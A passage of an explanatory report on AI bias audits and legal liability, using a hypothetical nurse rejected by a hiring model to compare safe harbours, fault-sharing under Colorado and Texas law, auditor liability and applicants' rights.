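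Texas also has one complete safe harbour. A federally insured financial institution counts as complying with the act's ban on discriminatory AI if it obeys all federal and state banking laws, which are binding, unlike a voluntary standard. No AI law described so far gives a company the same protection for passing an audit.

### One rejected applicant under four rules

Suppose a qualified nurse took two years off work for cancer treatment. A hospital's ranking model marks down long gaps in work history, and the hospital rejects her. The model's vendor had commissioned the kind of audit New York City requires, which compared results by sex and ethnicity and found every ratio above 0.8. Nobody tested how the model treats people who have been ill.

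Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe bias against disabled applicants as underexamined. They add that hiding a disability from a model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can infer it from other data. In this case, the model could have inferred it from the gap, even though the word "cancer" wasn't in its input.

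The nurse sues the vendor and the hospital, claiming that they failed to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination.

| Legal effect of the audit | What it does to her claim |
|---|---|
| None | The companies can't rely on the audit, but she still has to prove her case |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The court weighs the audit, and she can reply that it never examined gaps in work history |
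| Presumption of compliance | She must overturn the presumption, perhaps with data that only the companies hold |
| Full safe harbour | She loses, even if she can prove that the model was biased |

Treating the audit as evidence could even help her, because the audit shows that the companies knew how to test for bias and chose to test only for sex and ethnicity. The presumption and the safe harbour hurt her only if they cover more than the audit did. A legislature could limit either one to what the auditor tested, much as the European presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers. A clean result on sex and ethnicity would then be no defence to a claim about illness.

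Evidence of care would matter less if her claim didn't depend on anyone's carelessness. Some discrimination laws forbid certain unjustified outcomes no matter how careful the employer was.

The Texas act wouldn't help her much. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and a worse outcome for one group doesn't prove intent by itself. A bias audit measures outcomes, so even a very low ratio wouldn't establish a violation, though emails or design records might show intent. Cen and Alur similarly argue that audits that only query a system can't show what its developers intended.

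Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act. Consumers can complain through an official website, but the act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so a job applicant may not qualify. She would probably do better under ordinary employment law.

### Whether an audit should earn protection

Supporters of safe harbours argue that they reward audits no law requires. In the earlier model of voluntary schemes, this protection from lawsuits would count as a private benefit because competitors outside the scheme don't share it. A state that can't pass a mandate might still use such protection to persuade companies to hire auditors.

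Brundage and colleagues take no position on safe harbours in general but warn against giving companies "something for nothing". They argue that broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practice couldn't have prevented. The case is much weaker for a biased hiring tool, since the vendor could have tested it.

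The terms of a liability shield affect which kind of audit a company buys, as an example shows. Suppose a vendor's tool causes $20 million of harm a year, and the vendor pays for only half of it because many victims never learn why they were rejected. A thorough audit costs $3 million and leads to repairs that reduce the harm to $16 million. A shallow audit costs $0.5 million and changes nothing.

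| Rule | Audit the vendor chooses | Vendor's total cost | Total harm | Harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | None | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Any audit halves liability | Shallow | $5.5 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| Only a thorough audit halves liability | Thorough | $7 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| The law requires a thorough audit, with no shield | Thorough | $11 million | $16 million | $8 million |

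The broad shield leaves the harm unchanged and moves $5 million of its cost from the vendor to the victims. The narrow shield prevents harm, but victims bear more of it than they did with no shield. Victims do best under the mandate, which is also the most expensive rule for the vendor. A narrow shield is therefore easier to defend where a mandate is politically impossible than where a legislature could pass one.

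Both sides rely on argument because no AI law has yet offered developers protection from liability in return for passing an audit, so nobody can compare audited companies with and without that protection.

### Faults that lie between companies

A single hiring system can contain parts from several companies. Suppose one firm's software reads the nurse's CV and accurately records her two years of treatment as "no data". The vendor's model deducts five points for missing data, so she scores 88 instead of 93. Most of the vendor's customers interview everyone above 60, so the deduction rarely affects their decisions, but this hospital's cut-off is 90, so the deduction rules her out.

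An auditor who examined the CV reader alone would find nothing wrong, and one who tested the model with the usual cut-off might find very little. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each company in such a chain may believe it complies while the combined system discriminates. Employers often can't inspect the vendor's model, vendors can't see how each employer uses it, and auditors may lack access to both. The two researchers recommend auditing the whole system as an employer runs it. They base their case on published research and a reading of the laws, which shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

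Under Colorado's new law, the court in a state-law discrimination case divides fault between the developer and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the tool, according to how much each contributed. Suppose a court awards the nurse $100,000 and finds the hospital 60 per cent at fault and the vendor 40 per cent. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may collect only $60,000, because the new law doesn't make either company cover the other's share unless existing law already does.

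Colorado's law also limits what the companies can settle by contract. A large vendor might otherwise require every customer to pay for any discrimination claim, including claims arising from the vendor's own mistakes. The law voids such terms, though companies can still buy insurance.

A developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This protects a vendor whose customer misuses a tool, but gives vendors a reason to describe acceptable uses narrowly. If the instructions had advised against cut-offs above 80, the vendor might blame the hospital for the whole result. The court would then have to decide whether the vendor had sold or configured the tool knowing that the hospital would interview very few people.

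### The auditor's share of the blame

The Colorado rule divides fault between developers and deployers and does not mention auditors. Other law would determine whether the nurse could also sue the auditor. One question would be whether the auditor owed a duty to an applicant who never hired it or read its report. The breast implant litigation in France suggests that a certifier can be liable to people outside the contract, but the courts took more than a decade and issued conflicting rulings before reaching that point. That litigation also concerned medical device certification, which has settled rules that AI audits lack.

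Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could face liability far out of proportion to their fees. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 for checking a model that later causes $50 million of damage. A 5 per cent share of the damages would cost the auditor $2.5 million, more than the fees from 12 such audits. A careful firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which need outside review most. The audited company might also sue the auditor if an honest but unfavourable report hurt its sales or share price.

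They propose a limited safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They also warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor pays for harm within the scope of the audit. This would happen if a clean report protected the developer and another law protected the auditor who wrote it.

Protecting auditors from liability for every report would also remove much of the penalty for a false clean report, and that penalty helps keep auditors honest. Protecting them only for reasonable mistakes would keep the penalty for an auditor who fabricates a measurement or hides a finding. Courts would still have to tell a reasonable mistake from negligence, which will be hard until auditors agree on what competent work involves.

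Several organisations may also audit one developer together, with one testing biological risks and another checking security. Brundage and colleagues note that such teams can dilute accountability. If each organisation relies on another to ask about an unreleased model, all of them may sign the report even though none has examined the model.

### When a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can do harm if people stop checking for themselves. Suppose 20 hiring tools are seriously biased, and employers' own trials catch half of them, leaving ten in use. Then an audit that catches only six of the 20 becomes available. If employers trust it and stop their trials, 14 biased tools remain in use. If they continue their trials and catch half of those 14, seven remain.

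In this example, a tool that passes the audit has about a 15 per cent chance of being seriously biased, compared with 20 per cent before the audit. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the tool is not seriously biased, and the harm comes from treating it as proof.

New York's published bias audits are good evidence that some AI audits are weak, but there is much less evidence about how buyers, regulators and the public respond to weak audits. Membership of the chemical industry's voluntary programme may have made others less watchful, but the researchers measured emissions and not how closely others were watching. Whether AI audits have the same effect is still debated.

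Clearer reports would reduce the danger. Brundage and colleagues want every report to name the risks the auditor left out, explain why, and give the level of assurance for each conclusion. They also want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. A report on the hospital's tool might read "no large gap by sex or ethnicity at a cut-off of 60, for the version in use in March". A hospital using a cut-off of 90 would then know that the result didn't apply to it.

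### What the rejected applicant can see and challenge

Under New York City's law, the nurse could read the published ratios and the employer's notice, but she couldn't learn from either why the model ranked her low. Someone harmed by a frontier model in Illinois could read only the audit findings that the developer hadn't redacted. Colorado's new law would help the nurse more than either of those laws, even though it doesn't require an audit.

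If the hospital were in Colorado, it would have to tell her about the tool before using it, or post a prominent notice for applicants. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. She could then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

She could also correct wrong facts, such as a missing job, but not the score, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. She could ask for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool, look at the original evidence and know the main factors behind the result. In her case, a reviewer might see that the gap in her work history had nothing to do with how well she nurses.

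These rights would help an applicant challenge her own rejection, but an explanation of one decision can't show her whether the model treats everyone who has been ill as it treated her. An audit that compared hundreds of such people could reveal the pattern and help a regulator or court prevent similar decisions, though it wouldn't get her the job. Colorado requires the explanation but not the audit, and New York the reverse.

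In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, though people can still sue under existing discrimination law. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in November. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies will have too little time to prepare. He quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and complains that this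 promise isn't binding. That focus would make the nurse's case a low priority if the hospital failed to send her an explanation through carelessness, since nobody intended the model to reject people who had been ill.

The attorney general must report to the legislature in January 2028 and January 2029 on how many actions he has filed against developers and deployers, and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. That part of the law expires at the start of 2030, so these two reports may provide the only regular official figures on how the new duties work in practice.
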